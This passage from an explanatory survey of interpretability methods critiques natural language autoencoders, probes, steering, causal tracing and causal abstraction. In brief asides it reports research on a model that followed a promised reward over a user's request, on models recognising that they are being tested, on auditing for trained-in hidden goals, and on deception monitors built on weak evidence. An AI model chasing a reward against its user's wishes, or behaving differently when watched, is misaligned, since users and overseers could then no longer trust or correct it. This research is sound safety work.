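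Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, explain why a description can score highly and still contain false claims. Their example is a description that makes two claims: that the activation responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may contain all the information the reconstructor needs. If so, deleting the second would leave the score unchanged, and replacing it with a false claim might not lower the score either.

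An experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues partly supports this. They deleted single claims from descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims made it worse on average than deleting false ones, so the score favours true claims to some extent. But false claims on a related subject helped the reconstructor more than unrelated ones did. All of these claims were about the text. Nobody has run the same test on claims about what the model is doing with the text, the kind auditors care about most.

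Interventions are a better check, and the reconstructor makes them easy. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description of a poem that the model was about to rhyme with "rabbit" so that it mentioned a mouse instead. They converted both versions into activations and steered the model with the difference. About half the time, the model changed its rhyme accordingly. In another test, the model was told in a system prompt that it would be rewarded for even numbers, although the user had asked for an odd one. Changing "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description led the model to give odd numbers more often.

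These results show that the descriptions picked out something that affects the output, but Šekrst and Geld point out that the results do not establish what it is. It might be a belief about the reward, a record of the instructions or a tendency to produce a certain answer, since steering could have the same effect in each case. The second test was also fragile, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not reproduce the behaviour on Anthropic's public service.

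The same gap affects the figures for recognising tests. Signs of recognition became more common when the researchers steered the model towards thinking it was being tested, and tended to become less common when they made the test prompts more realistic. Some internal state evidently varies with how test-like a situation is, but it might reflect only how artificial the prompt looks.

Later work shows that a better score doesn't always mean a more useful description. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained several versions on Qwen3-8B, a smaller open model. Every measure of usefulness improved over the first 100 training steps. After that, the reconstructions kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at revealing the methods behind the model's mathematical answers and when a book was written.

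Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims by having another model reward true claims and penalize false ones near the end of training. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, instead had the reconstructor predict the range of activations that would fit a description, rather than a single activation. This kept the gains in usefulness and slowed the growth of false claims. Both changes make the descriptions more reliable about the text the model has processed, but claims about why the model behaves as it does still need to be tested separately.

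### "The metric moved"

yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a blog post from May 2026, describes two scoreboards on which people can judge interpretability research. One records whether researchers have learned something real about a model, and the other whether a chosen measure has improved. yogesh fears that "the metric moved" will become the only form of progress anyone recognises. Researchers would bear the cost of working with internals but abandon any line of work that lost to a cheaper method, whatever it had taught them.

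yogesh's example is the natural language autoencoder, which he or she expects to fail on both counts. Nobody can trace which part of an activation produced which part of a description, and a description may report reasoning that never took place. The first point is correct, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede it. The second is a serious risk, but the auditing game shows that the descriptions can be useful despite it.

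Google DeepMind's team anticipated much of this objection. A proxy task can be a test of understanding, such as finding a hidden goal that other researchers have trained into a model, or predicting what an intervention will do. The team also warns against optimizing too hard for any one measure. A lie detector that responds only to open admissions of lying could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss real deception.

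Karvonen and colleagues built a test of the kind the team recommends. In one of their cases, Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code that picks a random number, giving the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts. When they renamed the code's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake only once in 30 attempts. They collected many such edits, not all of which changed a model's behaviour, and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict from the original conversation which ones did. Natural language autoencoders, sparse autoencoders and a third tool that answers questions about activations did not improve its predictions.

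The same kinds of tool had helped in auditing games. Karvonen and colleagues think this is because a behaviour trained into a model often shows up as a concept that appears nowhere in the conversation, so an auditor can look for whatever is out of place. When a mistake arises naturally, its cause is usually already in the prompt, and the tools' output almost never includes causal claims. The test excluded interventions because they would come close to running the experiment that the predictor was supposed to predict.

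The episode partly supports both sides. Anyone who had looked only at the auditing game would have overestimated how well the descriptions explain behaviour, as yogesh feared. But another measurable task exposed the problem, and the pragmatists expect to correct their mistakes in this way.

Another objection is that some discoveries can't be planned. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader doubts that Newton or Darwin could have said beforehand how their theories would change the world. The team accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity, though its members disagree about how many. It thinks the field already has more than enough of this work, and asks researchers who do it to look for a testable prediction after a few weeks. That seems reasonable for choosing the next project, but it would be a poor test of whether an explanation is true,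 since Nanda's account of modular addition was right whether or not it made any model safer.

### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Some scientists worry more than engineers do about useful results that they don't understand. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), Mario Krenn, who researches AI for physics at the University of Tübingen, expects that computers will produce solutions physicists can no longer understand, probably in the near future. He finds this unacceptable because, in his view, the whole goal of physics is to understand things from first principles. He hopes that new tools, perhaps AI ones, could break such solutions into manageable pieces.

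Been Kim of Google DeepMind has tried, with Lisa Schut and others, to teach people some of what a neural network has learned. They studied AlphaZero, a system that learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any human. They wanted to find ideas that AlphaZero uses and grandmasters don't, and see whether grandmasters could learn them.

AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations. The researchers compared its activations along the continuation it selected with those along a worse one, and searched for a direction that was consistently stronger in the better continuation. Suppose two numbers in the activations are 3 and 1 in the better continuation, and 1 and 2 in the worse one. The direction (1, 0) separates them because it gives 3 for the better continuation and 1 for the worse one. The researchers preferred directions that used few of the numbers.

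Many such directions would be useless for teaching, so the researchers applied two filters. They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that strongly involved a direction, and kept the direction only if this helped the weaker version choose better moves in other positions of the same kind. They also removed directions that activations from human games accounted for well, since human players probably knew those ideas already.

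Four top grandmasters first tried to solve puzzles based on the remaining concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody explained the concepts to them in words. All four did better on the final puzzles than on the first ones.

The study had only four players, so it is weak evidence of how much others would gain, and some of the improvement may have come from getting used to the puzzles. It does show that a concept can be taught before anyone has a name for it. This is relevant to Ayonrinde and Jaburi's hope that people could learn a network's unfamiliar concepts from a good explanation, although the players here learned from examples instead.

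According to Newsroom America, the players' comments suggested that they had grasped some of the ideas behind the moves, but it was difficult to judge how fully. A grandmaster might have learned to recognise which move a position requires, or only that AlphaZero tends to prefer a certain type of move. Either would raise the score on similar puzzles. Researchers could distinguish between the two by testing players on positions that look similar but in which the usual type of move is a mistake.

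Finding the right move may be enough for a chess player, but physicists would want to explain a result to their colleagues and work out where it stops holding. They also have no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles to learn from.

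## What correlational and causal evidence each support

A researcher who has found only a correlation inside a network can be right about familiar cases but wrong about new ones. Steering, patching and ablation give stronger evidence than probes and feature labels, but researchers often overinterpret both kinds of result.

### What a probe can read

A simple probe can identify a word's part of speech from BERT's activations with over 97% accuracy. Joshi and colleagues note that this shows an outside classifier can recover parts of speech from the activations, but not that BERT relies on this information when it predicts words.

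A probe is itself a trained model, so its accuracy may come mostly from memorising labels. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed checking for this with control tasks, in which the probe has to learn random labels. For example, a researcher might roll a die for every word in the vocabulary, so that "cat" is always 3 and "run" is always 5. The numbers follow no pattern, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its number. If the probe scores 97% on parts of speech and 95% on the random labels, the 97% is weak evidence about how BERT organises grammar. It would be stronger evidence if the probe scored only 60% on the random labels.

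A probe can pass this check and still detect information the network doesn't use, as a probe on $h_2$ does in the toy network. Testing whether the network uses the information requires an intervention. In amnesic probing, which Yanai Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, researchers edit the activations to remove the information a probe uses, then check whether the model gets worse at its task. Elazar's team found that a probe's accuracy on a property did not correlate with how much the model depended on that property.

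A failed probe shows only that this kind of probe couldn't find the property. For example, a probe that computes a weighted sum of activations can't detect whether two of them have the same sign, although later layers could easily use that fact.

### Labels that fit untrained networks

Automatic feature labels are correlational too, so even when a label predicts well where a feature is active, the network may not have learned the concept in the label.

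Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, labelled features in networks with random weights. They compared trained models from Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with several random versions of each. In one version, they replaced every weight with a random number, keeping only the average and spread of each weight matrix. In another, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent input tokens. A third was the network before training. As a control, they ran the trained network on noise, giving each token a new random list of numbers every time it appeared.

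They trained sparse autoencoders on all of these and sampled 100 features from each. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the labels. They then gave the model texts with some tokens marked, and it predicted from a label whether the marked tokens were the ones that activated the feature. The score is the probability that the model rates a correctly marked text above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

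The control scored close to 0.5. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped. The random versions did relatively worse at the smallest sizes. This fits an earlier Anthropic result, where scores clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

A random network can produce such features because it still processes the same word consistently. In the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, one feature was active on the word "papers", whether the text was about sandpaper, student essays or a driver's documents. A label naming the word predicts this feature's activity well, but the network did not have to learn anything about papers.

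Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In trained networks the spread increased in later layers, where researchers expect more abstract features, while in random networks it tended to stay low. So the trained networks contained something that the random ones lacked and that the standard score did not capture.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, reversed the design by keeping a trained network, Gemma-2-2B, and making the autoencoders partly random. An autoencoder's encoder determines which features are active, and its decoder contains the feature directions. In some versions they froze one of these at its random starting values. In another they let the decoder's directions move, but only within a fixed distance of where they started. This last version did almost as well as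 ordinary autoencoders:

| Test | Ordinary autoencoder | Directions kept near a random start |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Score for automatic labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from single features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The causal editing test replaces some of the feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit changes the model's answer for which country Paris is in to Japan, but leaves its answer for the language spoken there as French.

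The match is less damaging than it looks, because training could still change the directions. Each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, so up to 36% of its squared length could lie outside the starting direction. Autoencoders whose directions could not move at all did clearly worse, with the causal editing score falling to between 0.57 and 0.62 and the reconstructed share falling to 0.58.

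A test on artificial data is more worrying for sparse autoencoders, because Korznikov and colleagues knew which features the data contained. They built it from 3,200 features, some common and some rare. Three of the four kinds of autoencoder they tried recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them common, while accounting for about 71% of the variation. The fourth recovered 43%. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations quite well even when most of its features are not the ones that produced them.

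### A dead salmon and a random network

In 2009 Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond. A scan divides the brain into thousands of small volumes, and the analysis tests each one. If researchers run 10,000 tests on noise and accept any result that chance would produce 5% of the time, about 500 results will look real. Correcting for the number of tests solves this problem.

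*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that research on networks has dead salmon of its own. It collects cases in which saliency maps, probes, sparse autoencoders, circuit searches and even causal abstraction gave plausible explanations of random networks. It proposes to use random networks as a null hypothesis, the uninteresting possibility that a finding has to beat. Researchers run their method on the trained network, repeat it on $B$ copies with random weights, and count the number of copies, $k$, that do at least as well. The p-value is then

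$$p = \frac{1 + k}{B + 1}$$

A trained network that beats all 20 copies has a p-value of 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. If even one copy matches it, the p-value rises to about 0.095 and the result is not significant.

The paper applies this test to probes. On 1,000 sentences from film reviews, probes on every layer of BERT predicted sentiment much better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were. In a third experiment, probes predicted the locations of places from the activations of a small Pythia model. The random copies in this experiment kept the trained embeddings, so the test measured what the layers after the embeddings added. The final layers beat the copies.

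Unlike the dead salmon's brain, which had no information about the photographs, a BERT with random weights has plenty of information about its input. It gives each word its own consistent activations, so a probe can read sentiment from them by learning, for example, that reviews containing "terrible" are usually negative. A similar result on a trained BERT therefore doesn't show that it learned to work out sentiment during training. It also doesn't show that BERT ignores sentiment, since the probe may be too crude to pick out what training added.

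*The Dead Salmons* itself describes passing this test as a very low bar. It attributes the deeper problem to incompatible explanations that can fit the same data, and recommends that researchers report how uncertain their explanations are. A random baseline is still worth including because it takes little effort to run and so many published scores have turned out to be achievable without any learning.

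### Edits that work almost anywhere

Interventions rule out correlates that have no effect on the output, such as $h_2$. They show that changing a particular part of the network affects the output, but further evidence is needed to show that the network normally uses that part for the function in question.

The average effect of steering can hide opposite effects on different prompts. Suppose adding a "politeness" direction raises a model's politeness score by 3 points on half of the prompts and lowers it by 1 point on the other half. The average rises by 1 point, so a paper could correctly report that the direction increases politeness, but anyone who expected an increase on a given prompt would be wrong half the time. Joshi and colleagues cite 2024 work by Daniel Tan and colleagues as a real case in which a probe could read a direction accurately but steering along it did not reliably change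 behaviour.

Even if steering works every time, it shows only that people can use the direction to control the model. The direction might mix several concepts, or it might work through a mechanism the model never uses on its own. Joshi and colleagues would want evidence that the direction works on new kinds of prompt and doesn't affect unrelated concepts before anyone calls it the model's own variable for politeness.

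Locating facts raises a similar problem. Kevin Meng and colleagues had used a form of patching called causal tracing to decide which layers to edit when they wanted to change a fact a model had learned. It works like this:

1. Run the model on "The Space Needle is in the city of". In one example, the probability of "Seattle" was 0.923.
2. Add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle" and run the model again. The probability fell to 0.001.
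3. On another noisy run, restore the original activations in a few neighbouring layers and see how much of the probability returns.

If it returned to 0.462, restoring the layers would have recovered half of what the noise removed. A large recovery looks like evidence that the model stores the fact in those layers, which would make them the layers to edit.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether causal tracing results predict how well edits at a layer work, using 652 facts that the language model GPT-J knew. For each fact, they compared the tracing result at a layer with the success of ROME, Meng's method for rewriting a fact in the weights of one MLP. The correlation was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's default, and near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and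 adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

Part of the reason is that ROME hardly ever failed. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at the other layers except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But the result matters for the same reason. If researchers can overwrite a fact at almost any layer, success at one layer is no evidence that the fact was stored there.

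Hase and colleagues then changed the editing task to make it more like tracing, with a noisy input and the true answer as the target. Tracing results were now related to editing success, but the choice of layer still predicted success much better. Causal tracing seems to measure something real about how information moves through the model on a given run, but it doesn't show where to edit.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found the same weakness in a case where the evidence had looked excellent. Earlier researchers used probes to pick out the 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads that seemed to carry truthfulness, and made the model more truthful by adding a direction to those heads' outputs. Wang and Veitch repeated this and compared it with editing 16 heads chosen at random. Editing the selected heads worked far better ($p \approx 10^{-8}$).

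But the direction came from the same activations that the probes had used to choose the heads, so the method favoured those heads. Wang and Veitch therefore used pairs of true and false answers to train the best edit for any given set of heads. Editing the selected heads now worked about as well as retraining the whole model for truthfulness, but editing random heads often did too. They then tried 24 random heads one at a time and found 5 that were each enough on their own, though none of the 5 had scored well with a probe. If those 24 were typical, about 200 heads in the model would each appear, by this test, to be where truthfulness is located.

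The selected heads kept a small advantage on multiple-choice questions, so they may have some special connection with truth. An optimised edit can also create a route that the model did not have before. The experiment therefore shows only that a successful edit can't reveal where truthfulness is located, and truthfulness may still have a particular location.

The experiments on months in Llama-3.1-8B are better evidence for a mechanism. The researchers moved activations from one ordinary run into another without training an edit to get the answer they wanted, and their account predicted which month or number the model would give. An edit that only has to push behaviour in a general direction can succeed in many more ways.

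Tests that restore activations also can't show that a part is necessary, only that it is sufficient. In the toy network that outputs the larger of $h_1$ and $h_2$, setting $h_1$ to 3 during a run on (0, 0) raises the output to 3, so $h_1$ is sufficient. But it isn't necessary, because $h_2$ can make up for its loss. According to *The Dead Salmons*, Thomas McGrath and colleagues found in 2023 that ablating apparently important parts of a language model could leave its behaviour unchanged because other pathways did the same job, which they called the "hydra effect". Researchers can detect such cases by both restoring and ablating a part.

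### Claims that outrun the evidence

Joshi and colleagues set out what common kinds of evidence support and what researchers tend to claim on the strength of them. The main cases are these:

| Evidence | What it supports | What people often claim | What the claim still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A probe predicts a property | The property can be read from these activations | The network uses the property | A change to the property's activations that alters behaviour |
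| A label predicts when a feature is active | The label fits the texts tested | The feature stands for that concept | Interventions, and texts that separate the concept from things that usually accompany it |
| Steering along a direction changes behaviour | The direction gives control on the tested prompts | The direction is the network's own variable for the concept | Success on other kinds of prompt, without side effects on other concepts |
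| Patching or ablating a circuit changes behaviour | The circuit affects behaviour on those prompts | This is *the* mechanism | Tests of necessity and a search for other circuits |

To see how common such gaps are, they rated the method and wording of 186 claims from 50 papers on Pearl's three levels. For 53.5% of the claims they could score, the wording could be read as a stronger claim than the method supports. In 12.4% the gap was two levels, as when researchers train a probe and write that the model "encodes" a property.

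These figures are rough because language models assigned the ratings, and seven of them agreed only moderately about the wording (0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Under the rating rules, "encodes" and "the circuit" also counted as claims at the highest level, although many researchers use "encodes" to mean only that a probe can read something, and "the circuit" to mean the one they found. Excusing these conventional phrases lowers the share to 47%. Joshi and colleagues warn that the figure doesn't measure how many findings are wrong. For example, one paper in their sample used very strong language about reverse-engineering an algorithm, and several other groups have replicated its results.

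The practical danger is to readers outside the field. An engineer who reads that a model "represents" deception in a certain direction may build a monitor on it without knowing that the evidence came from a probe tested on one dataset.

### Counterfactuals that a rerun can answer

Joshi and colleagues argue that counterfactual claims about networks remain largely unverifiable "without controlled supervision". For example, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and they ask what it would have produced if its layer 5 activations had been those for "The Colosseum is in". Pearl's method for answering such questions has three steps: infer the background conditions from the observed case, make the change, and work out the result with those conditions held fixed. They argue that patching carries out only the second step.

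As with a single neuron in the toy network, this is too pessimistic if the model is deterministic. The prompt is then the only thing to infer, so running the model on it again with the new activations completes the procedure.

The answer may not be very informative, though. Suppose the two prompts have the same number of tokens and the researcher replaces the whole residual stream at layer 5, at every position. All later layers then receive exactly what they would have received for the Colosseum, so the output must match the Colosseum output. The counterfactual is true, but it reveals nothing about how the model finds a landmark's city. Replacing only part of the stream is more informative, but it can create combinations of activations that no real prompt produces, and the network may respond to them through a pathway it doesn't otherwise use.

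Some counterfactual questions can't be answered even with full access to the network. Chatbots usually choose each word at random, according to the probabilities the network gives. If nobody saved the random numbers, a rerun can show how likely a different answer would have been, but not which answer the user would have received. In a long exchange, the outcome also depends on the world outside the network. For example, an AI agent's activations can't show how someone would have replied to a different email.

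To find out whether a model would have refused a request if it had not been trained on certain documents, researchers would have to train it again without them. They can do this with a small model but can rarely afford to with a very large one. Editing the existing model's weights and rerunning it can't answer the question, because nobody knows which weights the other training run would have produced.

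Researchers cannot in practice establish that a mechanism is the only one, or that it works on every prompt, because these claims cover too many cases. Rerunning the model can show that ablating one head would have changed one answer. To show that no other change would have done so, researchers would have to try an enormous number of changes or find a proof that covers them all.

Joshi and colleagues' objection has more force for counterfactuals about concepts, such as whether a model would have refused if it had recognised a request as harmful. In the toy network whose output is $h_1$, suppose a researcher decides that some concept corresponds to the sum of $h_1$ and $h_2$, which is 6 on the inputs (3, 3), and asks what the output would have been if the concept had been at 4 instead. Setting the neurons to 1 and 3 gives an output of 1, setting both to 2 gives 2, and setting them to 3 and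 1 gives 3. Each run is exact, but the outputs differ because the question didn't specify how each neuron should change. A rerun can answer the question only after somebody proposes which activations make up the concept and what stays fixed when the concept changes. Causal abstraction is a way to state such proposals precisely and test them.

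## How causal abstraction is defined and tested

To use causal abstraction, a researcher writes a simple algorithm for the task, proposes which activations correspond to each of its steps, and tests whether matching changes to the algorithm and the network have matching effects. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) mentions that scientists have applied the same theory to weather, brains and batteries.

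### Comparing pairs of pairs

A standard test case is a task that psychologists use to study reasoning about relations. The input is four objects, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$. The answer is true if both pairs contain identical objects or if neither does. With "==" meaning "is the same as", the task is to compute (a==b)==(c==d). An obvious algorithm has three steps:

$$\text{left} = (a == b), \qquad \text{right} = (c == d), \qquad \text{output} = (\text{left} == \text{right})$$

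We can turn this algorithm into a causal graph by drawing an arrow to each variable from the variables that determine it. Arrows run from $a$ and $b$ to left, from $c$ and $d$ to right, and from left and right to the output. We can intervene on the algorithm just as we can on a network, for example by setting left to false regardless of $a$ and $b$ and then running the later steps as usual.

Other algorithms give the same answers. For example, an algorithm could compute left and then compare it with $c$ and $d$ in a single final step, without ever storing right. A network's answers to ordinary inputs can't show which of the two algorithms it uses, because both are always correct.

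Geiger and colleagues built a network for this task by hand. A simplified version for whole numbers from 0 to 9 computes

$$p = |a-b|, \qquad q = |c-d|, \qquad s = |p-q| - 0.99(p+q)$$

and answers false if $s$ is above zero and true otherwise. When exactly one pair is equal, either $p$ or $q$ is zero and $s$ is slightly positive. In all other cases $s$ is zero or negative. The natural alignment map matches $p$ with left and $q$ with right, and translates 0 as true and every other value as false.

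### Two routes to the same result

We can now change the network in two ways that ought to agree. We can intervene on the network, let it run, and translate the result into the algorithm's terms. Or we can translate the intervention first, make it in the algorithm, and run that. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if both routes always end in the same place:

$$\tau\big(L_{I \leftarrow i}(x)\big) = H_{\tau(I \leftarrow i)}\big(\tau(x)\big)$$

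Here $L$ is the network, $H$ is the algorithm, $x$ is the input and $\tau$ is the translation. The expression $I \leftarrow i$ means setting the activations $I$ to the values $i$.

The base input, which we want to change, is (1, 1, 0, 5), and the source input, which supplies the new value, is (5, 8, 5, 5). An interchange intervention gives the base run the source's value for left.

| Run | Left | Right | Algorithm's output | $p$ | $q$ | $s$ | Network's output |
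|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | true | false | false | 0 | 5 | 0.05 | false |
| Source | false | true | false | 3 | 0 | 0.03 | false |
| Base with the source's left | false | false | true | 3 | 5 | −5.92 | true |

The network passes. This pair is a good test because both ordinary runs give false, so the network could not have passed by keeping its original answer or copying the source's. A network that had memorised the answers and represented $p$ without using it would still have answered false.

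How people use a network determines how to translate its inputs and outputs, but researchers have to discover the translation for the activations in between. Geiger and colleagues translate the activation on each input into the value the algorithm has on that input. If two inputs produce the same activation but different values in the algorithm, the proposed alignment has already failed. Activations that no input produces, such as $p = -2$, have no translation. Interchange interventions avoid these activations because they take every value from a real run.

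Exact abstraction requires agreement on every such intervention, including those that take left from one source and right from another. Geiger and colleagues' hand-built network accepts only three kinds of object, so it has 81 possible inputs, 6,561 ways to combine a base with one source and 531,441 ways to combine it with two, and a program can check them all. For almost any network that researchers did not build for this purpose, they can test only a sample.

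### Scoring a hundred swaps

Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of sampled swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree. For $N$ pairs of a base $b_j$ and a source $s_j$, and a variable $V$ such as left, it is

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\,L(b_j;\, V \text{ from } s_j) = H(b_j;\, V \text{ from } s_j)\,\big]$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ counts 1 for agreement and 0 for disagreement. If the base and source are always the same input, nothing changes in the swap and the formula gives ordinary accuracy.

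Suppose a trained network agrees with the algorithm on 88 of 100 pairs. Its accuracy is 0.88, compared with 0.5 for guessing if half of the correct answers are true. But in some pairs the base and the source have the same value for left, so the answer shouldn't change, and a swap that does nothing will pass. If there are 50 such pairs and the network passes them all, it has passed 38 of the other 50, or 76%. Swapping an irrelevant neuron would pass none of the other 50 but still score 0.5 overall, the same as guessing.

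This makes the choice of sample important. If someone draws the four numbers at random from 0 to 9, a pair is equal only one time in ten. The base and source then have the same value for left 82% of the time, so swapping an irrelevant neuron would score 0.82. A published accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without the score that a swap with no effect would get on the same sample.

According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a perfect score for every variable indicates that all possible interventions have the same effect on the network and the algorithm, though other algorithms might also score perfectly. A perfect score on a sample supports a weaker conclusion because it covers only the tested pairs.

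### Learning where a variable is

In the hand-built network a single quantity corresponds to left, but a trained network may spread each variable over many neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a network that tells whether two inputs are both 1. Its two hidden neurons are

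$$h_1 = 0.94x_1 - 0.34x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2$$

and it answers true if they add up to more than 1.8. Take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. If the base run gets the source's first input, the answer should become true. The hidden activations are (−0.34, 0.94) for the base and (0.60, 1.28) for the source. Swapping $h_1$ gives a sum of 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network still answers false. Swapping single neurons therefore suggests that the network doesn't represent its first input separately.

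The hidden activations are the inputs rotated by 20 degrees. If we rotate them back, the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1) again. Replacing the base's first number with the source's gives (1, 1), and rotating this by 20 degrees gives (0.60, 1.28). The sum is 1.88 and the network answers true. The network does encode the variable, but along a direction that combines both neurons.

Distributed alignment search, or DAS, learns the turn when nobody knows it. It works like this:

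1. The researcher freezes the trained network, writes an algorithm, and chooses a layer and a number of dimensions, $k$, for the variable.
2. The algorithm supplies the correct answer after the swap for a large set of base and source pairs. Geiger and colleagues used 640,000 pairs for the equality task.
3. A rotation matrix $R$, which starts out arbitrary, turns both activations onto new axes. The source's first $k$ coordinates replace the base's, and the inverse of $R$ turns the result back. If $P$ keeps the first $k$ coordinates and sets the rest to zero, the new activation is

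$$h_{\text{new}} = R^{-1}\big[\,P R\,h_{\text{source}} + (I-P) R\,h_{\text{base}}\,\big]$$

4. The network runs on from $h_{\text{new}}$. The training loss is $-\log$ of the probability it gives to the algorithm's answer, which is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 0.11 for a probability of 0.9.
5. Gradient descent adjusts $R$ to lower the average loss. The network's own weights never change.
6. The researcher then fixes $R$ and measures the accuracy on pairs that played no part in the training. Geiger and colleagues set aside 19,200.

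DAS was tested on a network with three layers of 16 neurons that had learned the equality task perfectly. With eight dimensions for each variable, the algorithm that stores both the left and right comparisons reached an accuracy of 1.00 in the first layer. The best alignment with groups of neighbouring neurons reached only 0.60. DAS scored 0.57 in the second layer and 0.50 in the third, as we would expect if the network has largely combined the two comparisons by then. An algorithm whose only intermediate variable is the identity of the first object stayed near 0.5 in every layer.

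These results are the best of three runs on the training pairs, and Geiger and colleagues charted accuracy on unseen pairs separately. *PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) uses three sets of pairs, one for fitting, one for choosing settings and one for the final test. This is better practice because trying many layers and sizes and reporting the best inflates the score. *PLOT* also shortens the search by first comparing how swaps at different places affect the output, then running DAS only where the effects look right. On multiple-choice questions, this took about a twentieth of the time of a full search and was nearly as accurate. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) removes another manual choice by learning how many dimensions each variable needs.

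A search this flexible might succeed even in a network that hasn't learned the task. To test this, Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on networks with random weights, which got the task right only half the time. DAS's accuracy stayed at chance in small networks but rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16 numbers in the input. They take the result for small networks as evidence that DAS can't create behaviour from nothing, but the result for large ones is a reason for caution with language models, whose layers are very wide.

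### Perfect scores that mislead

In the same paper, Geiger and colleagues studied a version of BERT trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ by a single word. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies the same sentence with "car" in place of "taxi". They proposed an algorithm with one variable for whether the first word implies the second and another for whether the sentences contain a negation. DAS matched this algorithm to the model with an accuracy of 1.00 in the ninth layer, a perfect score that would have been easy to misread.

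They then trained a second rotation inside the part of the activations that seemed to hold the relation between the words. It isolated the identity of a single word with an accuracy of 0.98, so BERT was apparently storing "taxi" and "car" there instead of the fact that one implies the other. Swapping both words also swaps the relation between them, so the original test could not distinguish the two cases. The same check on the equality network gave an accuracy of 0.51, which supports the claim that this network stores whether the first two objects match. Researchers should run this check whenever they name a variable after a relation.

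Like steering, a swap can work by a route the network doesn't normally use. Laird (2024), in *Distributed Alignment Search*, explains an example from Makelov and colleagues in which three neurons hold $x$, 0 and $x$, and the output is twice the second plus the third. The first neuron doesn't affect the output, and the second is always 0. Suppose $x$ is 3 in the base input and 7 in the source input. DAS could select the direction that weights the first two neurons equally. The swap then changes (3, 0, 3) to (5, 2, 3), and the output is 2 × 2 + 3 = 7, the same as if the swap had replaced $x$ with 7.

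Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. The researchers who developed DAS reply that activations normally occupy only part of the available space, so even a faithful direction will tend to include a component that later layers ignore. That may be a good defence of DAS in general, but the direction chosen in this example is still the wrong place to look for $x$. An ablation shows this, because setting the first two neurons to zero leaves the output at 3.

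### Swaps that should change nothing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) also starts with an algorithm and a proposal about which part of the network matches each variable, but the researcher doesn't have to say how activations translate into values. Interchange interventions usually change a variable and check for the predicted new answer, whereas scrubbing makes only replacements that should make no difference if the hypothesis is right.

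On the base input (1, 1, 0, 5), left is true and right is false. The part matched with left can therefore take its activation from any other input where left is true, such as (8, 8, 2, 6), and the part matched with right from any input where right is false, such as (4, 7, 3, 9). Parts that are irrelevant under the hypothesis take their activations from random inputs. In the hand-built network, $p$ stays at 0, $q$ becomes 6 and $s$ is 0.06, so the answer is still false.

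In the full procedure, the researcher works backwards from the output, making such replacements at every step. The researcher repeats this for many inputs and compares the network's performance with and without the replacements. A large drop means the network uses something the hypothesis left out. Redwood Research prefers replacing activations with those from other inputs rather than with zeros, because the hypothesis is that a part carries no relevant information, not that the network would work without it.

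Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out that scrubbing never intervenes on the algorithm. Scrubbing uses the algorithm only to decide which inputs can replace one another, so it tests a weaker claim, that the network treats inputs alike wherever the algorithm does. Redwood Research accepts that some incorrect hypotheses will pass. A vague hypothesis can pass too. If the hypothesis is only that the output depends on all four objects, it permits no replacements, so performance can't fall. But scrubbing is better at testing claims about what doesn't matter, since it disturbs all the supposedly irrelevant parts at once. A good hypothesis should pass both kinds of test.

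### Many methods as tests of an algorithm

The 2025 paper argues that most interpretability methods test some algorithm, even when nobody has written one down:

| Method | Algorithm it tests |
|---|---|
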